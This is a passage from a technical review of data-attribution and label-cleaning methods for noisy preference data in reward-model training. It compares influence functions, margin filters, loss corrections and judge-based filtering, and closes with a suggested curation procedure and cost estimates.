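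Scores for groups are somewhat steadier. In *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, the stability of influence scores across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for individual training tasks and 0.91 for tasks grouped by the process that generated them. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that influence patterns for whole domains of text were similar across most training runs, and that data order may matter more than initial weights. This is a reason to average each preference pair's score over several reward models trained in different orders. Vary and colleagues could predict from as few as two models how much averaging over more would improve the LDS.

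### Can the scores find planted examples in language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on 20 examples of harmful compliance mixed with harmless ones. For each harmful test answer, they checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20. They compared gradient methods with representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and needs no gradients. The results for Llama were:

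| Harmful share of training data | Gradient dot product | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

When 8% of the data was harmful, DataInf did about as well as random guessing, which would have been right 8% of the time. The dot product did far worse, so something must have pushed harmless examples to the top of its ranking. A few harmless examples with very large gradients could have done that. Cosine similarity, which was not tested, would have reduced their effect.

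The table also overstates how well representation similarity works, because it counts only the single top example. The method's top 20 examples contained 51% of the harmful examples for Llama but only 16% for Mistral, compared with 10 to 14% for the gradient methods.

Li and colleagues blame the poor results on errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence and, more fundamentally, that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. Their test also has a weakness, because the examples most similar to an answer are not always the most influential. If the training data contains 20 similar harmful examples, removing any one might change very little.

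Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, built a benchmark that compares attribution methods on several practical tasks. The table shows accuracy for data selection, average precision for finding unsafe examples, and the share of supporting examples in the top 50 for tracing facts:

| Task and model | Other baseline | Representation similarity | Gradient cosine | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
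| Select data for MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 60.2 (random) | 61.2 | 58.4 | 60.0 |
| Select data for GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 59.6 (random) | 59.2 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Select data for BBH, Llama-3-8B | 65.6 (random) | 65.9 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| Find unsafe examples, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.827 (WildGuard) | 0.989 | 0.567 | 0.627 |
| The same, with refusals added | 0.817 (WildGuard) | 0.585 | 0.442 | 0.372 |
| Trace facts, Pythia-1B | 0.305 (keywords) | 0.376 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
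| Trace facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.313 (keywords) | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.491 |

Neither gradient method beat the random average on any of the three selection tasks, though most of the gaps were small. In the search for unsafe examples, representation similarity with the largest model found nearly all of the fewer than 100 hidden among 10,000 ordinary chats. On Pythia-1B, LESS was slightly ahead, at 0.704 to 0.672.

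Attribution worked best for tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training data, such as Microsoft with Google, so that word matching would not reveal the source. Gradient methods clearly did best on Pythia-1B, but on the largest model, gradient cosine similarity only tied with representation similarity. Gradient cosine similarity beat the plain dot product on the safety and fact-tracing tasks for every model.

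The test with added refusals most closely resembles preference filtering, because its safe and unsafe examples share the same kind of prompt and differ in the response. Every attribution method lost precision on this test, as did representation similarity. A flipped preference label is even harder to detect, because both answers stay the same. Representation similarity can detect it only if it accounts for which answer the labeller chose. When Min and colleagues planted flipped labels, their two distance-based baselines did much worse than influence, so representation similarity's success on unsafe text probably doesn't extend to flipped labels.

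### Does deleting the top-ranked examples change the model?

Luo and colleagues cite *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* as evidence that influence has little advantage over random selection. In that study, Lee, Rosser and colleagues scored 25,000 fine-tuning examples for their effect on seven behaviours of OLMo-3 7B, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For most behaviours, neither EK-FAC nor any other method did better than deleting random examples. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

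The scores may still have been accurate. A language model judge that read every example also failed, and the behaviours appeared, some more weakly, even when the model trained only on coding problems. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned most of the behaviours in earlier training. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples caused them, so even a perfect score could not have found one.

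Their control experiment had a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, with 6,000 harmless chats. They then removed the 6,000 top-ranked examples and retrained:

| Ranking method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
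| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method, but the model retrained after EK-FAC filtering gave twice as many misaligned answers. With 800 answers per model, EK-FAC's result is not clearly better than that of random deletion. Differences between training runs might explain some of this, but a good detection rate evidently doesn't guarantee a good retrained model.

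### Errors that build up during training

Influence functions start from the finished model. Trajectory-based attribution instead follows the effect of one training step through all the later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied where its predictions go wrong. If a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ uses pair $k$, the predicted benefit to the final validation loss is

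$$\eta\, g_{val}^\top \left[\prod_t (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] g_k$$

The product runs over the later steps, each with its own learning rate and Hessian. With no later steps, the formula reduces to TracIn's dot product. Later steps partly undo the change, and they do so faster in directions where the loss curves sharply. In the two-feature example of quality and length, one step on pair B at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight on quality, but after seven more steps the remaining effect is negative.

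The formula assumes plain gradient descent, whereas nearly all language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam. Deng and colleagues found that this mismatch was the largest error they could trace to the training set-up. Their remedy, AdamW-influence, follows the running averages of past gradients that AdamW keeps, as well as the parameters. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects:

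| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error comes from treating the response to each step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left. The researchers therefore suggest looking only a few steps ahead and rescoring the data as training continues. In their data-selection tests, this often worked at least as well as looking ahead to the end of training.

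The "actual effect" is measured by leaving an example out of one step and replaying the rest of the run in the same order. This should be easier to predict than the effect in a new run with a different seed, so 0.276 for Llama is rather poor.

### Why don't the scores of duplicated pairs add up?

Filtering out hundreds of pairs by their individual scores relies on their separate effects adding up. Suppose a dataset contains 50 copies of one harmful pair, and deleting one copy would lower the validation loss by about 0.01. Adding the effects gives a predicted drop of about 0.5 for deleting all 50. But every deletion moves the parameters in the same direction, and the validation loss curves upwards, so each deletion helps less than the one before. Eventually the parameters pass the lowest point and the loss rises again.

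Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for this. Let $u_S$ be the sum of $H^{-1}g_k$ over the deleted pairs, $n$ the size of the training set and $H_{val}$ the Hessian of the validation loss. The predicted change in validation loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_{val}^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_S^\top H_{val}\, u_S$$

The first term is the usual sum. For identical pairs, it grows in proportion to the number deleted, while the second term grows with the square of that number. If the second term is 0.0002 for a single copy, the predictions are:

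| Copies deleted | Change predicted by the sum | Change with the interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 10 | −0.100 | −0.080 |
| 25 | −0.250 | −0.125 |
| 50 | −0.500 | 0.000 |

Deleting 25 copies gives the largest benefit, and deleting all 50 gives none.

Substituting the gradient of a preference pair into the second term gives an interaction between pairs $a$ and $b$ proportional to $w_a w_b\, d_a^\top H^{-1} H_{val} H^{-1} d_b$. This expression is positive when both labels push the reward model the same way, for example towards longer answers, and negative when they push in opposite directions. Pairs that share a bias therefore behave partly like duplicates, even if their texts have nothing in common.

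The correction still ignores the training curvature lost with the deleted pairs, which could make the parameters overshoot sooner.

Heo and colleagues compared the predictions with retraining on six combinations of small models and datasets. They used groups of similar examples, for which summing individual influence scores is least accurate. Adding the interaction term improved the rank correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. They then selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks. Average performance was 57.3 with ordinary influence, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the interaction term. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary influence scored 19% and random selection 47%. In a smaller test on images, the examples selected by ordinary influence came from only a few classes, which suggests that its poor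 results were due to redundancy among the selected examples.

Selecting the best 5% is a harder test than deleting the worst 10%, because the model trains only on the selected examples. A filter could avoid deleting too many pairs by removing them one at a time, updating the interaction term after each deletion, and stopping when the next deletion would no longer lower the predicted loss.

### Is a rough ranking good enough?

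Defenders of attribution reply that a ranking can be useful without accurate magnitudes. Bae and colleagues argue that influence scores can identify mislabelled examples even when they fail to predict retraining. Even a weak correlation with the true effects can make a ranking useful. If scores and true effects are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, about 22% of the pairs in the worst-scoring tenth truly belong there, compared with 10% of a random sample. That would help a person decide which pairs to reread first, but a program that deleted the whole tenth would mostly delete pairs that are not among the worst.

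Min and colleagues had people check the labels and found more wrong ones among the pairs scored as most harmful than among random pairs. That check is better evidence for this use than any of the retraining experiments. Automatic deletion also depends on the sign of each score, and the rewriting experiment by Luo and colleagues raised doubts about whether the signs are reliable.

The human check also used a reward model, unlike most of the other tests. Studies by Bae, Li, Jiao, Deng, Heo, Panda, Vary and their colleagues used classifiers, regression models or language models, and those by Lee, Luo and their colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. The main evidence for reward models comes from Min and colleagues' tests with planted errors and relabelling, and from Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, who retrained after deleting pairs. Zhang and colleagues retrained with DPO.

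An LDS for a reward model would be a more direct test, and it need not take much computation. Training a one-billion-parameter model twice on each of 50 half-size subsets of the 8,500 summary pairs that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used would take about as much computation as 50 training runs on the full set. Some of the subsets should leave out most of the low-scoring pairs, so that the test includes changes as large as those a filter makes.

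## How do other ways of handling noisy preferences compare?

Attribution requires a trusted validation set and a gradient for every training pair. Some alternatives need only the noisy data, and others use a stronger model to check the data. CleanRM and several related methods also start with a small trusted set but use it differently.

### Filtering by margin

The simplest approach is to train a reward model on the noisy data, score every pair with it, and delete the pairs with the lowest margins. Yeh and Li did this by averaging the margins from eight reward models per dataset, then trained a language model on the remaining pairs with DPO. The average reward of its answers rose by 0.03 to 0.33 points on three datasets and fell by 0.22 on the fourth, even though they reported the best of four removal levels.

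A margin filter can find only labels that go against the pattern in the rest of the data. If labellers consistently favour long answers, the model gives the biased pairs positive margins, and the filter flags correct labels on pairs where a short answer won. An influence score can avoid this if the validation set is free of the bias. In Min and colleagues' test with planted length bias, influence scores were much better at finding the errors than low label confidence was.

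Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, keep the pairs with the largest margins, regardless of sign. This filter removes close calls, whether or not their labels are wrong, and keeps pairs even when the model strongly prefers the rejected answer. Labels on close calls seem less reliable. When GPT-4 judged 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each, it agreed with the recorded label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest.

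The mathematical argument for this filter is weaker. Lin and colleagues compare the loss from a single label with the average loss over many labellers. For a pair with margin $m$ whose chosen answer wins with probability $p$, the squared difference is $(1-p)^2m^2$. They argue that large margins make $(1-p)^2$ small, but they also make $m^2$ large. If $p = \sigma(m)$, the squared difference is zero for tied answers and peaks at a margin of about 1.3, so it doesn't justify dropping the closest pairs first.

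The reported "calibrated accuracy" is also higher after filtering. This measure depends on the size of the model's margins, so training on widely separated pairs could raise it without improving the ranking.

### Comparing labels with similar examples

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar texts. It uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Both sets contain the training answers, one with their recorded labels and the other with the model's predicted labels. The mismatch between two points is the distance between their texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) plus the disagreement between the label and the prediction.

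SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the data, such as 80%, and leaves out the examples that match worst. If an answer has a low rating but the model scores it and similar answers highly, it has no close match and is left out. The developer has to choose the share. An error that similar answers have in common will still look consistent, so SelectiveRM can miss it, as a margin filter can.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses gradients without a trusted set. The method nudges the model in the direction that most reduces the average margin of a training batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. To a first approximation, the fall is the dot product of the pair's margin gradient with the batch's average. The method therefore downweights pairs with a high dot product, which a gradient-similarity filter would favour.

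With 20% of labels flipped, flipped pairs still made up 30% of the lowest-weighted fifth and 17% of the highest-weighted fifth. One possible reason is that each pair's gradient is part of the batch average, so a long gradient increases its dot product with that average. Length can't be the whole explanation, because weighting by gradient length alone gave worse results on a standard chat benchmark (33.5% against 35.7%).

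### Correcting labels during training

*PLC-DPO*, published in August 2026, corrects labels while the language model trains. It compares each pair's margin with a running average of recent margins and divides the pair's weight among three possibilities. A margin well above average suggests that the label is right, one well below suggests that it is flipped, and one close to average suggests a tie. The loss then mixes the ordinary DPO loss, the same loss with the label reversed, and a penalty on large margins. Training starts with plain DPO because early margins carry little information.

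Its AUC for detecting random flips was 0.73, compared with 0.80 for influence functions on planted length bias and 0.71 on sycophancy, though the data and errors were different. Random flips contradict the general pattern, so they should be easier to find from margins alone than length bias or sycophancy.

The method's average win rate over plain DPO was 60.5% across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, against 55.5% for the next-best method. A reward model judged most of these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 AlpacaEval 2 answers instead, the method scored 56.8% and ROPO, a rival that combines filtering with a noise-resistant loss, scored 56.5%.

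Removing the flip option lowered the average win rate on the smallest model from 59.0% to 51.6%, which seems to conflict with Yeh and Li's finding that deletion beats flipping. The results may differ because this method blends the ordinary and reversed losses according to the evidence, so it doesn't have to reverse a label outright. It also relies mostly on plain DPO for pairs where none of the three possibilities clearly stands out.

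### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If labellers swap every pair's label with the same probability $\eta$, a developer can correct the loss without knowing which labels are wrong. With $\ell(m)$ for the Bradley–Terry loss at margin $m$, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(m) - \eta\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\eta}$$

For example, if a pair's better answer scores 1 point higher and $\eta$ = 0.2, the ordinary loss is 0.313 with the right label and 1.313 with the wrong one. The corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020 with the right label and 1.647 with the wrong one. The right label occurs 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the ordinary loss on clean data.

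The correction works only on average. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the formula simplifies to $\ell(m) - \eta m/(1-2\eta)$. Every pair, including those with wrong labels, therefore pulls the model harder towards its recorded label than it would under the uncorrected loss. The extra pulls cancel only if correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs share the same parameters. A model flexible enough to memorise each pair would fit the wrong labels even more strongly.

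Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose another correction, the Unbiased Reward Model (URM) loss. Apart from a constant, it is minus the log of the probability of seeing the recorded label once flips are possible:

$$L_{URM} = -\log\big[(1-\eta)\,\sigma(m) + \eta\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

With unlimited data, both corrections lead to the same margins as long as the model can represent them. They treat individual pairs very differently, however. With $\eta$ = 0.2, the pull of a single pair is:

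| Margin for the recorded label | Bradley–Terry | Average-corrected loss | URM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The URM loss nearly ignores a pair that strongly contradicts the model, much as if a filter had removed it.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each loss and used them to pick the best of 20 answers from a language model. GPT-5 then compared the picks with the language model's default answers. The win rates for Llama-3.2-3B, with extra labels flipped at random, were:

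| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% / 20% / 40% flipped | TL;DR, 0% / 20% / 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 |
| Average-corrected | 79.9 / 78.3 / 72.4 | 77.3 / 77.7 / 68.6 |
| URM | 81.4 / 78.9 / 72.6 | 82.8 / 83.2 / 77.5 |

The average-corrected loss hardly helped, which makes sense because uniform flips shrink the margins between answers without changing their ranking, and picking the best answer depends only on the ranking. The URM loss gained 1 to 3 points on HH-RLHF and 3 to 8 on TL;DR, probably because strongly contradicting pairs affect it less.

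### What if the flip rate varies between pairs?

A single flip rate is unrealistic because people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Suppose labellers would prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time in every pair, for a true margin of 1. Half the pairs have no flips and the other half have 40%, so the average rate is 20%. With enough data, the reward model would learn these margins:

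| Pairs | True margin | Plain loss | Either loss corrected for 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 40% flips | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correction doubles margins that were already right but barely improves the wrong ones. A strong length bias could make wrong labels outnumber right ones among some kinds of pair. In that case, correcting for any noise rate below one half pushes the margins of those pairs further in the wrong direction.

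Wang and colleagues argue that $\eta$ only needs to be at least as high as the worst pair's rate. Their proof assumes that, without noise, everyone would prefer the same answer in each pair. For real preferences, a high $\eta$ exaggerates agreement. At $\eta$ = 0.2, for example, the URM loss gives an 80:20 split the same target as a unanimous vote, an infinitely large margin.

Methods designed for noise can also fail when the errors are structured. When Cho and colleagues flipped labels according to answer length, Dr.DPO, a noise-resistant version of DPO, performed worse than plain DPO when at least 20% of the labels were flipped. Their own method degraded smoothly and stayed ahead.

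### Asking a stronger judge

A judge trained on other data can catch errors that a reward model trained on the noisy pairs would reproduce. Yeh and Li used a committee of six public reward models and deleted pairs by majority vote. Of the 13 cleaning methods they compared, this one gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. It beat no cleaning by 1.29 points on HH-RLHF, 0.14 on UltraFeedback, 2.16 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.33 on HelpSteer2. Some of the gain may reflect biases shared by the committee and the evaluator, which was also a reward model.

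In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the largest effort of this kind, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. People first reviewed a small set, using search engines to check facts and running code where needed. Strong language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

After each round, the team tested a reward model on the human-checked pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they found up to eight similar new pairs to label. Like attribution, this method uses a small trusted set to decide which training pairs to focus on, but it compares text embeddings instead of gradients. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the team used reward models and language models to filter the remaining millions of pairs automatically.

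The resulting reward models were trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The one built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, which was almost nine times as large. The team also compared earlier reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, and their own earlier model had a higher average than any version with a modified loss. Better data seems to have helped more than modifying the loss, though the second comparison covers only one family of models.

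Filtering with a judge can also distort a dataset by removing more examples of some tasks than of others. Djuhera and colleagues combined five datasets and kept the pairs whose prompts were good and whose labels matched an external reward model's ranking. Llama-3.1-8B's average benchmark score was only slightly higher with this filtered data (54.16) than with TuluDPO, the best single dataset (53.96). The share of information-seeking prompts had dropped from 49% to 29%, and scores for following instructions had fallen. Adding back about 20,000 selected pairs raised the average to 56.04. An attribution filter could cause the same problem if its validation set underrepresents some tasks.

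Language models that act as judges also need checking. *AURA* (2026) starts with a language model's preferences and a small set of human-checked pairs. It trains a network to estimate how likely each of the model's choices is to match a person's, then has people label selected pairs and repeats the process.

### CleanRM: using trusted labels to estimate noise

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use trusted data to estimate a separate noise rate for each example. Their October 2026 method handles feedback on single answers, such as a like or a dislike, instead of preference pairs. For each answer $x$, a small network predicts the probability $\mu$ that a good answer gets a bad label and the probability $\nu$ that a bad answer gets a good one. The recorded label $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, then becomes

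$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

With $\mu$ = 0.3 and $\nu$ = 0.1, a recorded 1 becomes 1.5 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.17. These values make sense only on average. If 70% of such answers are truly good, 52% will get a good label, and the average recovered label is 0.52 × 1.5 − 0.48 × 0.17 = 0.70.

The network trains by optimal transport. It adjusts the noise rates so that the noisy answers and their recovered labels match the trusted answers and labels as cheaply as possible, with costs based on text similarity and label disagreement. The reward model then trains on a version of the corrected loss with each answer's own rates. For an answer recorded as good, this is

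$$\tilde\ell(x,1) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell(x,1) - \mu\,\ell(x,0)}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

where $\ell(x,1)$ and $\ell(x,0)$ are the ordinary losses for the labels good and bad.

The recovery in the first step is puzzling because it never moves an individual wrong label towards the right one. Whatever the noise rates, a recorded 1 becomes 1 or more, and a recorded 0 becomes 0 or less. If matches are scored by squared disagreement, every score is lowest when the noise rates are zero, so training wouldn't push the network to find noise. The method rescales the scores within each batch, which may change this, but the paper doesn't explain it.

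### How well did CleanRM work?

Pan and colleagues converted the ratings in three datasets to good or bad labels, kept 5% of the training data as trusted, and flipped some labels in the rest. The chance of a flip depended on another reward model's prediction for the answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in labels that the model explains, on clean test data. A negative R² means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average.

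| Method | Trusted data | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| MW-Net | Yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| IEG | Yes | 0.123 | 0.434 | 0.728 |
| L2B | Yes | 0.256 | 0.452 | 0.747 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one noise rate for all | Yes | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
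| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Separate noise rates account for most of the gain on HelpSteer, where using a single rate lowered R² from 0.343 to 0.100. However, CleanRM's mean absolute error on HelpSteer was higher than the best rival's (0.163 compared with 0.076). The test also favors CleanRM because a reward model generated the noise, which a similar network could learn to predict, while human errors may be less regular.

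The improvement carried over to reinforcement learning. With reward models trained on the noisy PKU-SafeRLHF labels, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety on HarmBench without correction, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.522, 0.667 and 0.696.

Of the methods in the table, MW-Net, IEG and L2B are closest to gradient similarity. They learn weights for training examples by checking whether a step on the weighted data lowers the loss on the trusted set. To a first approximation, the benefit of giving an example more weight is the dot product of its gradient with the trusted set's gradient. These methods recompute that signal as the model changes, whereas a filter usually computes it once.

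All three did worse than SelectiveRM, which uses no trusted data. This is a reason for caution about gradient similarity, but not a direct test of it. MW-Net, for instance, computes each example's weight from its loss alone, so two examples with equal losses get the same weight even if their gradients point in opposite directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) adapts reweighting to DPO and replaces the trusted labels with the model's own confident predictions. This saves labelling but removes the independent evidence that could reveal a bias shared by the model and the noisy labels.

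CleanRM's trusted sets were also fairly large. At 5% of the data, they would contain about 1,400 to 5,900 answers if the datasets were the size reported in the team's SelectiveRM paper. In Min and colleagues' tests, influence scores needed only 50 to 100 validation pairs to detect a known bias.

### Which methods has anyone compared with attribution?

Direct comparisons with attribution exist for only a few of these alternatives:

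| Alternative | Comparison with attribution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the label | Influence, on planted bias (Min and colleagues) | Influence found more errors |
| Language model judges from 2024 | Influence, on planted bias (Min and colleagues) | Influence found more errors |
| GPT-4 scores or a reward model as a filter | LossDiff-IRM, with DPO (Zhang and colleagues) | LossDiff-IRM usually won |
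| Committee of reward models | None among Yeh and Li's 13 methods | Unknown |
| Skywork-Reward-V2's human and AI checks | None | Unknown |
| URM loss | None | Unknown |
| PLC-DPO | None | Unknown |
| SelectiveRM and CleanRM | Only reweighting methods related to gradient similarity | Both beat MW-Net, IEG and L2B |

LossDiff-IRM also uses the model's own margins, so its success can't be credited to attribution alone. The table doesn't compare the pairwise accuracy of a reward model retrained on influence-filtered data with that of one retrained on data filtered by an alternative method.

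The most relevant comparison for attribution methods would give every method the same trusted pairs. It should include a simple baseline that fine-tunes a public reward model on those pairs, then removes the training pairs whose labels the model confidently contradicts. This baseline would also use the trusted set to counter a known bias, but it would not need gradients for the training pairs. If influence scores could not beat it, their extra computation would be hard to justify.

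## What does this mean for curating data in an RLHF pipeline?

Crowdworkers' preferences are now one of several kinds of feedback that developers use to train language models, and the leading laboratories publish little about how much they still rely on them. Anthropic presumably still employs crowdworkers, since its system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) and for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) both have a section on them. OpenAI's public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content lists public, partnership, synthetic and human-generated data, but these categories are too broad to show how much of the data consists of preference labels. OpenAI's safety overview of the same model attributes its better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning.

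In open research, language models often label the preference pairs. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a study of story writing, trained its reward model on pairs labelled by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept only the pairs on which the models largely agreed. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so training needs no preference labels. Preference pairs still matter for qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which no program can check.

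Attribution works the same way whether a person or a language model chose the preferred response, but it may be more useful for AI labels because a language model tends to repeat its mistakes. Keeping only pairs that several models agree on removes some random errors but none of the biases the models share. Validation pairs checked by humans could expose those biases.

### A workable procedure

The best-supported use of attribution scores is choosing which preference pairs people should reread. So automatic deletion should come later, and only after a check.

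1. Collect trusted pairs from the same source as the training data, and split them into a validation set and a test set. Detection got much worse when Min and colleagues took their validation pairs from a different dataset. About 50 to 100 pairs may be enough to expose a known bias, but a general-purpose set probably needs more, with the longer answer winning half the time.
2. Train the reward model two or three times in different data orders, and save a checkpoint after the first epoch. Scores vary between runs, and a model that has memorised a wrong label gives that pair almost no gradient.
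3. Score every training pair at the early checkpoints and average the results. Compute gradient similarity as well as influence, since it costs almost nothing extra once the gradients exist. If both give the same worst pairs, the choice between them hardly matters.
4. Mix the 100 worst pairs with 100 random ones, and have people judge them without seeing the original labels, as Min and colleagues did. If the two groups have similar error rates, stop there.
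5. Correct the labels that the readers reject and drop the ties. Then read a sample of 50 pairs from each lower band of the ranking. Delete the unread pairs in a band only if its labels are wrong clearly more often than random ones, and don't flip unread labels, because that adds errors unless more than half of them are wrong.
6. Retrain on the filtered data, on all the data, and on data with the same number of random pairs removed, with several seeds for each. A fourth version that removes the pairs with the lowest margins would show whether the gradients were worth computing.
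7. Compare the models on the untouched test set with a paired test, and report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter one did. A filter that only replaces one length bias with another will raise one figure and lower the other.

For the first step, *OSReward* (2026) is a good example of careful labelling. It is a benchmark for reward models that judge AI agents operating computers. Three annotators labelled each recording independently and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. Writing down reasons discourages snap judgements and helps separate mistakes from differences in taste.

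The random-removal control shows how much of a change comes from having less data. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed the 10% of training tokens that had done most to improve a model's score on a biosecurity test. The loss on that test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens. This is strong evidence that the scores found useful data, but it is easier to make a model worse by removing helpful data than to make it better by removing harmful data. A filter for preference data has to make the model better, and the best result so far is a gain of 1.5 points that could be chance.

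The test set may cost more than everything else. If two reward models disagree on 10% of the test pairs, detecting a 1.5-point difference between them takes about 3,500 pairs. If three readers each spend two minutes on every pair, the labelling takes 350 hours. Ordinary held-out pairs need no extra labelling, but if errors in their labels halve the measured gain, the test needs four times as many pairs.

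### What does scoring cost?

For Min and colleagues' reward model, the gradients of 100,000 pairs would take 15.6 terabytes uncompressed and 24.4 gigabytes compressed. Compression also saves time, because DataInf uses every training gradient twice, first to build its curvature correction and then to score each pair. If there isn't room to store the gradients, it has to compute them all again.

| Data and model | Method | Time | Source |
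|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 pairs, Llama-3-8B with LoRA | DataInf | 28.8 hours | Min and colleagues |
| 100,000 pairs, Llama-3-8B with LoRA | DataInf with compressed gradients | 11.1 hours + 92 seconds | Min and colleagues |
| 5,000 pairs, Llama-3.2-1B | Gradient similarity | 9 hours 58 minutes | Zhang and colleagues |
| 5,000 pairs, Llama-3.2-1B | LossDiff-IRM | 4 minutes 59 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |

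Computing and compressing gradients takes nearly all of the 11.1 hours, and a developer can keep and reuse the results. Scoring the same pairs against another validation set takes a couple of minutes, plus about 0.4 seconds for each new validation pair. After one overnight run, a developer could therefore check for length bias, flattery and formatting bias the next morning.

The gradient scores took Zhang and colleagues about 4.4 seconds per training pair, roughly eleven times as long as Min and colleagues needed on a model eight times the size. The difference probably comes more from the implementation than the method, so Zhang and colleagues' ten-hour total is a poor guide to how long gradient similarity has to take. The 3,000 validation pairs took nearly four of those hours. LossDiff-IRM, which needs only forward passes, took five minutes, not counting the time to train its second model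 on the validation set. At the same speeds, 100,000 pairs would take five days with gradients and under two hours with forward passes.

At two minutes a pair, one person would need about 3,300 hours to reread 100,000 pairs. More careful work takes longer, and *OSReward* took about 800 hours for its labels, reviews and final checks. Prices for human labels depend on the contract, but if readers cost \$20 an hour and a rented GPU \$3, rereading everything would cost about \$67,000 and the 11.1-hour scoring run about \$33.

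Readers still have to check the pairs after scoring, so a fairer comparison is the cost of finding one wrong label. At the error rates in Min and colleagues' human check for length bias, a reader would find one every 4.3 minutes among the 100 worst pairs and every 15.4 minutes among random ones. At the assumed prices, the savings in reading time would cover the scoring run after about nine wrong labels. This leaves out the engineer's time, which would probably cost more than the GPU, and the error rate will fall as readers move down the list. A strong language model could also reread every pair for less than human readers would cost, without computing gradients.

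### Current tools

Three recent tools reduce the engineering work. One of them, dattri-LLM, collects gradients from an existing training program without changing its code. It works with TRL, a widely used preference-training library, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, who developed it, it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

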